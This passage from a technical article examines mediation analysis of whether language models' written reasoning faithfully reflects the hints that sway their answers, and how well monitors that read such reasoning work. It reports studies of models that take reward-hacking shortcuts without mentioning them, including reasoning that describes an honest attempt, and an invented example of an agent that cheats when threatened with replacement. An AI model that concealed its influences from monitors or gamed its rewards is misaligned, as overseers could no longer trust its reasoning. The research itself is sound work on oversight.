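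Sharing randomness between two texts is also hard. A different prompt shifts the model's probabilities for the next token, so the same random number can pick a different token. If moving 18% of the probability would turn one prompt's next-token distribution into the other's, the best possible method makes the two runs pick the same token 82% of the time. In Mahale's simulations, reusing the random number made them match 63% of the time with a vocabulary of 32 tokens but only 0.4% of the time with 100,000, which is closer to the size of a real vocabulary. The best method needs both prompts' probabilities at every step, which requires an extra pass through the model.

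### Replay at temperature zero

Even at temperature zero, which removes the random numbers, the same prompt can produce different text. According to Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), as quoted by Willison (2025), the main cause is that the load on the server varies, and with it the number of requests the server processes together. This slightly alters the arithmetic, which can change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks. The article rejects the common explanation that parallel calculations on a graphics chip finish in an unpredictable order, since repeating the same matrix multiplication on such a chip gives identical results every time.

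In the company's test, which Mahale summarises, 1,000 completions of one prompt at temperature zero produced 80 different texts, which first differed at the 103rd token. After the company replaced the software routines with versions that give the same result for any batch size, all 1,000 completions were identical. Even then, an exact replay works only on the same type of chip with the same software version.

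An evaluator who compares one temperature-zero run under each prompt could therefore mistake a change in server load for an effect of the hint. To measure this noise, the evaluator can replay some transcripts with nothing changed and count how often the answer differs. If 3% of unchanged replays give a different answer, a swap that changes 3% of answers is no evidence of an effect. The noise affects forced answers less than long continuations, because the pasted text is fixed and the model writes only a few more tokens.

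## What reasoning-swap experiments have found

Several research groups have run full or partial reasoning swaps on language models. In most of these experiments, the written reasoning affected the answer, often strongly, even when the reasoning never mentioned the hint that had shaped it. Researchers disagree about whether this effect is a reason to trust the reasoning.

### Altered questions

In 2024, Paul and colleagues used mediation analysis to study how faithfully language models reason, which they believed no one had done before. They changed the question instead of adding a hint, and gave the model each version of the question with the reasoning written for the other. Each effect is the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, from the original question with its own reasoning.

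| Task | ChatGPT, indirect | ChatGPT, direct | GPT-4, indirect | GPT-4, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions that need several facts) | 15.3 | 9.1 | 40.0 | 22.2 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 56.3 | 1.0 | 21.0 | 30.0 |
| Causal understanding | 21.1 | 27.4 | 29.1 | 48.0 |

In mathematics, GPT-4's indirect effect was much smaller than ChatGPT's. Paul and colleagues found that GPT-4 identified the pasted steps as wrong and then generated correct ones, so the smaller effect doesn't mean that it relied less on its own reasoning. The effect might have been larger if they had forced an immediate answer.

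They also tested twelve models on reasoning that GPT-4 had written. On StrategyQA, ChatGPT's indirect effect was 15.3 points with its own reasoning but only 2.6 with GPT-4's, so the result can depend heavily on which model wrote the reasoning.

Most later studies add a hint without changing the question. The right answer stays the same, so a change in the model's answer suggests that it was influenced by a hint it should usually have ignored. These studies also tend to use each model's own reasoning, and to record probabilities or take many samples instead of grading a single answer.

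### Hints that the reasoning does not mention

Zaman and Srivastava published their study in December 2025 and have since revised it. They began with three small models that have no special training in long reasoning (Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3-8B and Gemma 3 4B) and three sets of questions: StrategyQA, OpenbookQA and ARC-Easy, the last two on school science. They used three kinds of hint:

- **Professor.** A sentence says that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is a certain option.
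- **Metadata.** The answer appears in XML markup, as if someone had left the question's data file in the prompt.
- **Black squares.** Four solved examples mark the correct option with black squares, and the new question marks the suggested option in the same way.

In one of their examples, the question is what kind of electrical path a computer needs. Without a hint, Llama-3.2-3B or one of the other models reasoned correctly that the path must be complete, or "closed". With a metadata hint for "open", the reasoning was that the path must be unobstructed and therefore open, with no mention of the metadata.

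For reasoning like this, they computed two effects. Here p(prompt, reasoning) is the probability the model gives to the hinted option:

direct = average of p(hinted, unhinted) − p(unhinted, unhinted)

indirect = average of p(unhinted, hinted) − p(unhinted, unhinted)

The 95% confidence intervals come from 10,000 bootstrap resamples, with a correction for bias and skew. Under the professor hint, the interval for the indirect effect excluded zero for all three models on all three datasets. The pasted reasoning made the hinted answer more likely, even though neither the prompt nor the reasoning mentioned a professor.

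Neither effect was consistently larger. For Gemma, the direct effect was significantly larger on OpenbookQA and ARC-Easy. For Llama-3-8B, the indirect effect was larger on StrategyQA and OpenbookQA, but that result probably rests on few texts. Llama-3-8B often wrote nothing after a hint, and in a related test only 16 of its 150 StrategyQA texts and 24 of its 175 OpenbookQA texts were usable.

The direct effect was generally larger for metadata hints and the indirect effect for black squares. Zaman and Srivastava suggest that the metadata gives the answer away, so the model can reach it without reasoning, while the squares are subtle enough to work through the reasoning. This is plausible, but the hints also differed greatly in how many answers they changed. On ARC-Easy, the metadata moved Gemma to the hinted answer on 2,282 of 2,376 questions, and the squares did so on only 69. Those 69 may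 be questions on which Gemma's answer was uncertain and almost any change to the prompt would have led to different reasoning and a different answer. The indirect effect would then be large whether or not Gemma had detected the squares.

Zaman and Srivastava repeated the analysis with the combined probability of all the options other than the hinted one. The indirect effect was again different from zero under the professor hint, while some direct effects were not. They conclude that the reasoning can work by lowering the probability of the other options as well as by raising that of the hinted one. However, if the model gave all its probability to the listed options, any gain for the hinted option would equal the loss for the rest. The two analyses can differ only if some probability goes to text that isn't an option letter, so part of this finding may concern the format of the answer.

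They then tested two larger models, Llama-3.3-70B and the reasoning model Qwen-3-32B, on StrategyQA and OpenbookQA. Under the professor hint, the indirect effect was significant for Llama-3.3-70B on both datasets and for Qwen-3-32B on StrategyQA. They could not test Qwen-3-32B on OpenbookQA because all its reasoning there contained words from the hint.

Under metadata hints, Qwen-3-32B's indirect effects were *negative* on both datasets. Its hinted reasoning, pasted after the plain question, made the hinted answer less likely than its unhinted reasoning did. Zaman and Srivastava suggest that reasoning may sometimes weaken a hint's influence. But the fall in probability can't have been very large, because they always chose a hinted option that the model had not picked without the hint, so its probability usually started low. Odds ratios could make such a fall look large. A drop from 2% to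 0.5% is only 1.5 percentage points, but its odds ratio is about 0.25.

### From two pure effects to odds ratios

Like Zaman and Srivastava, Paul and colleagues report two pure effects, which need not add up to the total. Suppose a study like Zaman and Srivastava's gave these invented average probabilities for the hinted answer:

| | Unhinted reasoning | Hinted reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| **Prompt without the hint** | 0.10 (odds 0.111) | 0.40 (odds 0.667) |
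| **Prompt with the hint** | 0.30 (odds 0.429) | 0.85 (odds 5.67) |

The direct effect would be 20 points and the indirect effect 30, which add up to 50, but the hint raises the probability by 75 points in total. The other 25 points are the mediated interaction, which neither pure effect includes.

The odds ratios from the same cells are:

| Effect | Odds ratio |
|---|---|
| Pure direct | 0.429 / 0.111 = 3.86 |
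| Pure indirect | 0.667 / 0.111 = 6.00 |
| Total direct | 5.67 / 0.667 = 8.50 |
| Total indirect | 5.67 / 0.429 = 13.2 |
| Total effect | 5.67 / 0.111 = 51 |

The pure effects multiply to 23, less than half the total effect. A study therefore has to report the fourth cell, the hinted prompt with its own reasoning. It also has to report the percentage in each cell, because readers can't calculate an odds ratio from a difference in percentages alone. A rise of 20 points gives an odds ratio of 3.86 if it starts from 10%, but 2.25 if it starts from 40%.

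If a study kept only the questions on which the model switched to the hinted answer, that selection would almost guarantee a high value in the fourth cell. The total odds ratio would then apply only to those questions, not to the whole benchmark.

### How the influence builds up through the text

The transplant experiment by Macar and colleagues shows where in the text the influence lies. They pasted longer and longer openings of hinted texts after the unhinted prompt, using DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B and 40 questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

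The share of continuations ending in the hinted answer usually rose gradually, without a jump at any one sentence. When the hint was removed, the model continued from the biased reasoning without correcting it. Across all the texts, the word "Wait", which often begins a reconsideration in these models' reasoning, was 30% less frequent when the prompt contained the hint. Someone reading a single transcript could not notice this, because nothing in the text shows where a reconsideration is missing.

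A follow-up analysis, *Unfaithful CoT transfers across model families, and resistance isn't reasoning*, gives figures for 28 of the questions. The model gave the hinted answer 30.3% of the time when it started from the plain question and 99.3% of the time after the complete hinted text, which is a pure indirect odds ratio of about 326. The exact figure means little, since a final rate of 98% would have given 113, and the texts came from runs that had already ended in the hinted answer. The source list for the experiment contains 47 entries but only 38 different questions, so the 40 problems probably include repeats.

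The follow-up pasted the same texts into two much smaller models. It also added a control that the original experiment lacked, pasting in reasoning that the 14-billion-parameter model had written without a hint and that led to the *correct* answer.

| Model and pasted reasoning | Answer counted | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, hinted | hinted | 29.6% | 92.5% |
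| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, correct | correct | 33.4% | 90.7% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, hinted | hinted | 29.9% | 77.1% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, correct | correct | 36.4% | 84.1% |

The smaller models followed sound and biased reasoning about equally well. When Qwen3-1.7B did not give the answer a text argued for, this was usually because it was already more likely to give a different answer, and the same was true when the text's reasoning was correct. We should therefore expect a large pure indirect effect whenever a text argues for an answer, and such an effect is not evidence that hinted reasoning influences the model more than other reasoning does.

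The kind of hint affects the timing. In *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026) compared a fabricated clinical finding that supports a wrong option with a bare statement that the option is correct. They used the same 14-billion-parameter model and 40 texts that followed the hint without mentioning it, 20 for each kind of hint. They removed the hint from the prompt, cut each text every four sentences, and sampled 30 answers from each cut.

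The wrong answer typically reached a rate of 50% about 35% of the way through the text with the fabricated finding, but only after 72% with the bare statement. A false finding may give the model something to reason about from the beginning, whereas a bare statement mainly affects which conclusion it settles on. But Linzmayer and Elhadad didn't compare these results with unhinted reasoning, so they can't rule out that the later rise is how this model normally commits to an answer.

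A hint may also reduce how much individual reasoning steps matter. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), adding a hint sharply reduced the number of steps that were consequential for the answer but left the total number of steps about the same. The number of consequential steps barely changed in the five of 100 examples where the model resisted the hint. A stronger direct effect of the prompt on the answer would explain the drop, since it leaves less for the reasoning to decide. The drop would also occur if many steps supported the same answer, because removing any one of them would then change little.

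### When the model needs its reasoning to answer

Critics of hint experiments point out that the questions are often easy enough to answer without reasoning, so the model may decide first and write a justification afterwards. They argue that on harder tasks the reasoning has to contain the computation that produces the answer, so a monitor that reads it should see what matters.

*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) tested this on tasks that models can't do without reasoning. In one, a model read a patient's symptoms, history and laboratory values and chose among ten thyroid diagnoses. The exposure was one fact about the patient, which the researchers removed by deleting its sentence from the prompt. They used only cases where the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the correct diagnosis when it had to answer immediately.

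To estimate how often a fact mattered, the researchers compared the model's accuracy with and without it. If the model is right 50% of the time when given the patient's sex and 40% of the time without it, then at least 10 of every 50 correct answers depended on that fact. In the cases they studied, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of Qwen3-8B's correct answers. A note on whether there was a query about the patient's use of thyroxine, a thyroid hormone, influenced at least 24%. The reasoning almost never used either fact in an argument. Some texts may have repeated one of these facts when listing the patient's details, but the researchers did not count this.

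The model might still have needed the reasoning only for other parts of the diagnosis, while the patient's sex affected the answer directly at the end. To check, Bürger and colleagues ran one of the two mixed cases. They took reasoning written from a prompt that omitted the patient's sex and forced an early answer at 20 points along it to find where the model's leading answer stopped changing. At that point, they put the patient's sex back into the prompt, kept the reasoning fixed, and measured how much the probability of the correct diagnosis changed.

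The researchers fixed both the words of the reasoning and the model's stored internal states for it, so that only the last step before the answer could draw on the restored fact. This direct effect was about 7% of the total effect for sex and 14% for the thyroxine note. When they fixed only the words, as an ordinary swap does, the figures were 8% and 22%. Most of the influence therefore seems to have depended on the reasoning, even though the reasoning did not disclose it.

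We can't subtract these figures from 100% to get an indirect share, because the direct effect is measured on a forced early answer and the total effect on the final one. The results also come from a single diagnosis and only 13 or 14 patient records per fact, although each record had 1,000 reasoning texts. They are still better evidence than the pure indirect effects, because they show that supplying the fact without the reasoning it would have produced does little.

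### Does silent influence make the reasoning more trustworthy?

When a hint works mainly through reasoning that never mentions it, Zaman and Srivastava count this in the reasoning's favour. They argue that the text helped produce the answer, so it is not just a justification added afterwards. They also argue that an explanation in words has to compress a vast amount of computation, and that leaving something out makes it incomplete rather than unfaithful. The forum essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* adds that people also leave influences out of their explanations, and we don't normally expect otherwise.

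The opposing view goes back to *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023), which found that models' explanations can misrepresent the true reason for an answer. On this view, the indirect effect makes explanations more misleading, because a reader who sees three facts in favour of B will think that they led the model to B, even though the professor's opinion led the model to pick those facts. In 2025, Barez and colleagues likewise argued that written reasoning is neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability.

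A pure indirect effect is not enough to show that a model's reasoning is more than a justification. If the model had selected B before writing any reasoning and then written a persuasive argument for it, pasting that argument after an unhinted prompt would still make B more likely. Zaman and Srivastava's results contain a likely example. When they replaced Gemma's hinted reasoning on StrategyQA with three dots and left the professor's hint in the prompt, all 83 answers stayed the same. The indirect effect in that setting was still significant, so the reasoning was persuasive even though the model gave the hinted answer without it.

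The thyroid experiment is more convincing on this point, because the model could hardly ever reach the diagnosis without reasoning. But it also weakens the case for trusting reasoning just because it matters, since the text still did not show that the patient's sex had influenced the diagnosis.

As evidence for incompleteness, Zaman and Srivastava generated 128 responses per question and looked at those that followed the hint. They estimated the chance that at least one of several such responses would mention it. For Gemma and the professor hint, this chance was close to 90% with 16 responses. They conclude that the model can report the hint but often leaves it out. However, if each response had only a one-in-eight chance of mentioning the hint, 16 responses would still contain at least one mention 88% of the time, and someone who read a single response would usually see no mention of it.

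They reply that random mentions would produce similar growth for every kind of hint, whereas the curves for metadata and black squares stayed nearly flat for most models. But a low enough rate of mention also gives a flat curve. If a model mentions a hint once per thousand responses, the chance of at least one mention in 16 responses is still below 2%. The curves show that models mention some hints more readily than others, but we can't infer from them whether the responses that don't mention the hint are faithful.

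The comparison with people is fair, but what the explanation leaves out matters. A patient's sex can be a legitimate consideration in a diagnosis, and a doctor might not think to mention it. But if an explanation omits the influence of a job applicant's race, or of a hint that the model should have ignored, it hides what the reader wants to check.

Reasoning that doesn't mention a hint may still help a monitor, and the critics' argument also goes too far if it implies otherwise. When a hint acts through an argument, the argument may contain a flaw, such as the claim that a computer needs an open electrical path. When the hint acts directly, there may be nothing wrong in the text. Linzmayer and Elhadad measured how well a small model could pick out misled answers by reading the reasoning alongside the case without the misleading hint. In every test, the chance that the monitor rated a misled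 run as more suspicious than a clean one was lower when the reasoning didn't mention the hint than when it did, by between 5 and 22 percentage points.

When given a description of typical misled reasoning, the monitor caught 78% of all misled decisions by gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and 41% of those by the 14-billion-parameter model, with false alarms on 5% of clean runs in both cases. When it read only the visible response, it caught at most 32% for any of the three models tested. These figures are probably optimistic because the researchers wrote the description after studying the same data, but the reasoning did give the monitor useful information.

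Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, distinguished more sharply between the reasoning's influence on an answer and the model's honesty about that influence. They asked three models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, and inserted a reason to leave out an obvious choice into the model's reasoning. Qwen3-8B normally included the obvious choice 99.6% of the time, but only 7.8% of the time after an inserted remark about hating humans. When asked why, it gave the inserted reason in only 1% of cases. This is evidence against relying on models' later explanations, but not against reading their reasoning, which stated the cause plainly here.

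How often this dispute matters depends on the model. In Young's tests of twelve open models, the share of hint-driven answers whose reasoning acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. For the model with the highest share, an experiment limited to reasoning that doesn't acknowledge the hint would cover only about one in ten hint-driven answers.

The essay *unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* defends monitoring on different grounds. It accepts that a hidden influence can nudge reasoning towards some harmful behaviour, but argues that a model can't carry out a complex scheme this way because it would need to work out the details in writing. Bürger and colleagues similarly expect hidden influences to become visible once a model has to devote many consecutive steps to them. The experiments here can't settle this, because almost all of them study a single choice, such as a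 letter or a diagnosis, which a slight bias can change. A better test would swap the reasoning of an agent that has to plan over many steps, and would use a reason to misbehave in place of the hint.

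## Labelling errors and selected transcripts

Unlike a reasoning swap, a regression on saved transcripts needs a label for the reasoning. A judge has to read the reasoning in every transcript and decide whether it argues for B, and the judge's mistakes carry over into the estimated effects. The estimates also depend on which transcripts the evaluator keeps, and many studies keep only some of them.

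### Mistakes unrelated to the answer

A judge's *sensitivity* is the share of texts arguing for B that it labels correctly, and its *specificity* is the share of the other texts that it labels correctly. Suppose a judge in the professor example has a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.95, and makes mistakes at the same rate whatever the prompt and the answer. It then finds 280 of the 400 hinted texts that argue for B, and wrongly adds 30 of the other 600. On average, the evaluator would see these counts:

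| Prompt | Judge's label | Runs | Answers of B | Share answering B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hint | argues for B | 115 | 58.25 | 0.507 |
| No hint | does not | 885 | 66.75 | 0.075 |
| Hint | argues for B | 310 | 258 | 0.832 |
| Hint | does not | 690 | 222 | 0.322 |

For the hinted prompt with unhinted reasoning, the mediation formula now gives 0.832 × 0.115 + 0.322 × 0.885 = 0.38 instead of 0.27. The pure direct effect rises from 2.59 to 4.30, and the total indirect effect falls from 2.50 to 1.50.

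Labelling errors make both links of the indirect path look weaker than they are. The hint appears to make arguments for B more common by 19.5 percentage points (from 11.5% to 31%), when the true increase is 30. Among hinted runs, an argument for B appears to raise the chance of answering B by 51 points, when the true increase is 70, because each labelled group contains some runs that belong in the other. Multiplying the two estimates gives an indirect effect of 10 points instead of the true 21, and the analysis wrongly includes the other 11 points in the direct effect.

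If a judge does better than chance and its mistakes don't depend on the prompt or the answer, those mistakes shrink both links and so always move the total indirect effect towards 1. The total effect stays at 6.46 because its calculation doesn't use the labels, so checking it won't reveal the problem.

### A judge that sees the answer

Some reasoning is hard to label, such as a text that weighs B against C and stops without a clear preference. A judge that knows the model answered B may read this text as an argument for B. Suppose a judge makes only one kind of error. When the model answers B without arguing for it, the judge labels the reasoning as an argument for B half the time.

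| | Correct labels | Mistakes unrelated to the answer | Judge influenced by the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels that are right | 100% | 89% | 96% |
| Pure direct effect | 2.59 | 4.30 | 1.85 |
| Total indirect effect | 2.50 | 1.50 | 3.49 |
| Total effect | 6.46 | 6.46 | 6.46 |

This judge makes the indirect effect too large because its label partly records the answer. If the hint still raised B answers from 12.5% to 48% but no text ever argued for B, there would be no indirect effect, yet this judge's labels would give a total indirect effect of 1.65.

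We can't tell from a judge's accuracy alone which way the estimates are wrong. Hiding the answer from the judge and deleting sentences that state it makes the remaining mistakes more likely to shrink the estimated indirect effect.

### High agreement with poor detection

Zaman and Srivastava tested their judge, the open model gpt-oss-20b, on 100 transcripts that they had labelled by hand. In all 100, the hint had changed the model's answer. The judge classified each transcript by whether the reasoning clearly stated that the hint had influenced the answer. Its labels matched the hand labels 80% of the time, but its *precision* was only 36%, meaning that about a third of the transcripts it flagged acknowledged the hint. Its *recall* (sensitivity) was 31%.

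These figures imply the following counts:

| | Judge: acknowledges the hint | Judge: does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Hand label: acknowledges the hint** | 5 | 11 |
| **Hand label: does not** | 9 | 75 |

The agreement comes almost entirely from the 75 texts that both the judge and the researchers labelled as not acknowledging the hint. Only 16 of the 100 texts acknowledged it, so a judge that always answered "no" would have agreed with the researchers 84% of the time, more often than the actual judge did.

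A stronger judge, GPT-4o, reached 87% agreement and 80% precision on the same texts. But its figures imply that it found only 4 of the 16 acknowledgements, one fewer than the weaker model. Because there were so few acknowledgements, its higher agreement came mostly from raising fewer false alarms.

A judge this weak would make mediation analysis by regression almost useless. If a judge with gpt-oss-20b's error rates labelled the arguments in the professor example, the total indirect effect would fall from 2.50 to 1.06. Zaman and Srivastava's mediation results probably don't have this problem, because they come from reasoning swaps on texts that don't contain the hint's words.

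Young reports that three ways of detecting acknowledgement, applied to the same 10,276 cases, gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. For the professor hint, agreement was as low as 0.06 on the *kappa* scale, where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. Different definitions of acknowledgement, rather than random labelling, could explain such low agreement. Two of the methods gave rates of 97.3% and 53.9% for this hint, and with rates that far apart, kappa can't exceed about 0.06, even if every text that passes the stricter test also passes the looser one.

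### Correcting the counts with hand labels

If the evaluator knows the judge's sensitivity and specificity, the true number of texts arguing for B in any group of runs is

true count = [labelled count − (1 − specificity) × runs] / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The evaluator applies this correction separately to each combination of prompt and answer. For example, 480 hinted runs answer B, and the judge labels 258 of them as arguing for B. The corrected count is (258 − 0.05 × 480)/0.65 = 360, the true number. Correcting all four combinations restores the original table and effects. If the judge's mistakes depend on the answer, the evaluator needs a separate sensitivity and specificity for each combination.

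When few texts argue for B, a small error in the judge's estimated accuracy can cause a large error in the formula's corrected count. Among the 875 unhinted runs that don't answer B, the judge labels about 57 as arguing for it, although only 20 do. If the evaluator estimated the specificity as 0.93 instead of 0.95, the corrected count would be −7. Small hand-labelled samples easily produce errors of this size. For instance, a judge that finds 5 of 16 acknowledgements could have a sensitivity anywhere from about 14% to 56%.

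It is usually safer to estimate the true labels directly:

1. Sort the runs into eight groups by prompt, judge's label and answer.
2. Draw about 50 runs at random from each group, or all of them if there are fewer.
3. Have a person label these texts without seeing the prompt, the answer or the judge's label.
4. In each group, multiply the share that truly argue for B by the number of runs.
5. Add up the results to rebuild the table of counts, and apply the mediation formula.

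In the example, the judge labels 222 of the hinted runs answering B as not arguing for it. If a person reads 50 of these texts and finds that 24 do argue for B, the evaluator moves 48% of the 222, or about 107 runs, into the other group. The true number of mislabelled runs is 108.

This method can't produce negative counts, and it works even if the judge saw the answer. The confidence interval should come from a bootstrap that resamples both the hand-labelled texts and the questions. The shares apply only to this set of transcripts because they depend on how common arguments for B are. If two people often disagree about what counts as an argument for B, the definition must be improved before any correction can help.

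### Labels that change meaning during training

An evaluator may compare the effects before and after training to see whether the reasoning has become more or less important. The comparison can fail if the model starts to write differently, even when the judge and its instructions stay the same.

Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes an example from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Google analysed a small training run, separate from any production model, to estimate the effect of training that acts directly on a model's written reasoning. During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but solutions with the features of a shortcut became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in a comparable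 run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, which is good evidence that direct pressure on the reasoning caused the decline in mentions.

Suppose M records whether the reasoning states a plan to take a shortcut. After such training, the label M = 0 covers both reasoning that contains no such plan and reasoning that still works towards the shortcut but avoids the words the judge uses to detect it. The second kind lowers the judge's sensitivity.

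Suppose the model in the professor example changed its wording but not how it used its reasoning, and the judge went from recognising 88.8% of its arguments to 63.6%, with no false alarms. The total indirect effect would seem to fall from 2.09 to 1.55, and the pure direct effect to rise from 3.09 to 4.16. An evaluator might wrongly conclude that the model had begun to bypass its reasoning.

Labelling a fresh sample by hand at each stage of training would detect this if a person could still recognise the plan, but sometimes nobody could. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports that some models learned to take shortcuts while their reasoning described an honest attempt at the problem. This happened when training included a KL penalty, which discourages the model from moving far from its original behaviour. A careful reader would correctly find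 no plan in such a text, so better labels wouldn't help. The evaluator would need a reasoning swap to find out whether the text still affected the behaviour.

### Keeping only some of the runs

Studies of hints often keep only the runs in which the model switched to the hinted answer. Every hinted run then has Y = 1, so a regression has no variation in their outcomes to explain. This selection also changes which texts the evaluator pastes in reasoning swaps. In the professor example, 40% of all hinted texts argue for B, compared with 75% of those that end in B. If pasted texts behave as the mediation formula assumes, using only the texts that end in B would raise the pure indirect effect from 3.77 to 11.1.

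The selection also makes it hard to compare models. On ARC-Easy, a set of science questions, Zaman and Srivastava's professor hint switched Gemma's answer on 1,427 of 2,376 questions and Llama-3.2-3B's on 161. The estimates for the two models therefore describe very different sets of questions.

Other studies keep only correct answers. Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, reviewed the selection rules in 18 papers. They found that a few analyses used this rule, including part of the *Thought Anchors* study, and that others kept only runs where the model gave the same answer with and without reasoning.

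To measure what the rule does, they gave models arithmetic problems in which each step depends on earlier ones. They then changed one intermediate value, posed the edited problem separately, and checked whether the model's new answer was the one that followed from the change. Let C = 1 if the model solved the original problem, and A = 1 if it gave the right answer to the edited one. The average of A over all problems is their measure of faithfulness. Restricting it to problems with C = 1 changes it by exactly

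gap = Cov(A, C) / P(C = 1)

The covariance, Cov(A, C), is the share of problems with A = C = 1 minus the share that would have both if A and C were unrelated. The formula needs no causal assumptions because it follows from the definition of a conditional average. For the model GLM-5.3, the counts over 1,000 problems were:

| | Edited problem right | Edited problem wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Original right** | 299 | 216 |
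| **Original wrong** | 208 | 277 |

The measured faithfulness is 507/1,000 = 50.7% over all problems and 299/515 = 58.1% over those the model had solved, a gap of 7.4 percentage points. The formula gives the same gap: (0.299 − 0.507 × 0.515)/0.515 = 0.074. Three other models had gaps of 1.6, 2.4 and 6.0 points, although the two smallest could be due to chance.

Part of the gap reflects the difficulty of the problems. GLM-5.3 solved 75% of the originals with one editable operation and 42% of those with seven. Its success on the edited versions fell from 92% to 32% over the same range. Keeping only correct answers therefore favours easy problems. Differences between problems with different numbers of operations account for 42.8% of the gap, and Pan and Pan couldn't attribute the rest. Reweighting the solved problems to match the full set on the number of operations removed only 23% to 34% of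 the gap.

Shortcuts could also produce a gap. If a model can reach a correct answer either by reasoning or by copying a cue, correct answers that didn't rely on reasoning must mostly have come from the cue. Selecting only correct answers therefore changes the mix of reasoning and copying. Pan and Pan detected no use of cues in their main runs, but their detector would miss a model that copied a correct cue without mentioning it.

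The experiment is less informative about reasoning than its title suggests. The researchers edited the problem, not the model's written reasoning, so A is a second test of whether the model can solve nearly the same problem. A model that solves one version is, unsurprisingly, more likely to solve the other. The formula still holds for any yes-or-no measure, including whether an answer follows an edit to the reasoning.

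When a hint points to a wrong answer, keeping only correct runs would remove every run with Y = 1. An evaluator can instead restrict the questions, for example to those the model usually gets right without a hint, as long as a separate set of runs is used to choose them. The effects then apply to those questions, and the restriction introduces no bias because it doesn't depend on the runs under analysis.

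### Samples enriched with misconduct

When misconduct is rare, an evaluator may save every transcript that contains it and only a small share of the others. Suppose an agent sometimes cheats, the exposure is a threat of replacement, and M records whether the reasoning questions the rules. These numbers are invented:

| Prompt | Reasoning | Share of that prompt's runs | Probability of cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
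| No threat | questions the rules | 10% | 2% |
| No threat | does not | 90% | 0.1% |
| Threat | questions the rules | 40% | 6% |
| Threat | does not | 60% | 0.2% |

The agent is run 100,000 times under each prompt and cheats in 2,810 of the 200,000 runs. The evaluator saves the transcripts of all the runs with cheating and a random sample of 2,810 of the 197,190 clean ones.

This multiplies the odds of cheating by 197,190/2,810, or about 70, in every group. The odds ratios between groups don't change, so the outcome model's coefficients for the prompt, the reasoning and their product are still right. Only the intercept changes, from −6.91 to −2.66. With no threat and no questioning of the rules, the fitted probability of cheating rises from 0.1% to 6.6%. As Caubet and colleagues explain, the exact formulas use this intercept, so the error changes the estimated natural effects. The mediator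 model is also wrong, because the sample contains too many runs with cheating, and reasoning that questions the rules is more common in those runs.

Caubet and colleagues correct both regressions with weights. If π is the rate of cheating in all runs and p is the rate in the sample, each transcript with cheating gets weight π/p, and each clean one gets (1 − π)/(1 − p). Here π is 1.405% and p is 50%, so the weights are 0.028 and 1.97.

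| Effect | All runs | Enriched sample, no weights | Enriched sample, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure direct | 2.70 | 1.73 | 2.70 |
| Total indirect | 3.29 | 5.13 | 3.29 |
| Total effect | 8.89 | 8.89 | 8.89 |

The total effect is again right in every column, so it gives no warning.

The weights require the true rate of cheating. An evaluator who drew the sample can calculate it from the number of runs, but someone who receives a ready-made collection may have to guess. Even a poor guess helps. Setting π to 5% instead of 1.4% would give estimates of 2.54 and 3.50, much closer than the unweighted estimates.

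The ExactMed package applies the weights to both regressions when the analyst supplies the rate through its `yprevalence` option. In the R code given earlier, both calls to `glm` would need the weights. The average over questions would need them too, because an enriched sample contains too many questions that invite cheating. The standard errors that `glm` prints are wrong with such weights, so the intervals should come from the bootstrap.

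These weights assume that the saved transcripts are typical of all runs with the same outcome. This assumption fails if a monitor that reads the reasoning found the misconduct, since it would more easily catch an agent that questions the rules in writing. Suppose the monitor caught every cheating run in which the agent questioned the rules but only half of the other cheating runs, and the evaluator dropped the runs the monitor missed. Even with otherwise correct weights, the estimated total indirect effect would be 3.63 instead of 3.29. The evaluator can avoid this by identifying cheating from the agent's actions, or by checking a random sample of the runs that the monitor did not flag.

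## Choosing a scale and reporting the share that ran through the reasoning

Even with correct labels and no selection, the same four cells can give different impressions of a hint, depending on how the evaluator compares them. The effects so far have mostly been odds ratios. An evaluator could also divide one probability by another, which gives a *risk ratio*, or subtract one from the other. In the professor example, the three scales give these results:

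| Effect | Odds ratio | Risk ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure direct | 2.59 | 2.16 | 14.5 points |
| Total indirect | 2.50 | 1.78 | 21 points |
| Total direct | 1.71 | 1.37 | 13 points |
| Pure indirect | 3.77 | 2.80 | 22.5 points |
| Total effect | 6.46 | 3.84 | 35.5 points |

If the prompt changes first, the direct effect is larger than the indirect effect on both ratio scales but smaller in percentage points. This is because the direct effect starts from 12.5%, where a change of a few percentage points is a large relative change.

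### For and against odds ratios

The direct and indirect odds ratios multiply to give the total odds ratio, and both can be estimated with logistic regression. Risk ratios also multiply, but their size depends on which answer the analyst codes as 1. The hint makes B 3.84 times as likely, but it divides the probability of "not B" by only 1.68. The odds change by a factor of 6.46 under either coding.

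A risk ratio also can't stay the same across all questions. A hint that makes B five times as likely when B starts at 10% can't make it five times as likely when B starts at 50%. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026), which is about pooling clinical trials, cites Doi and colleagues' argument that this limit makes the odds ratio more "portable" between populations.

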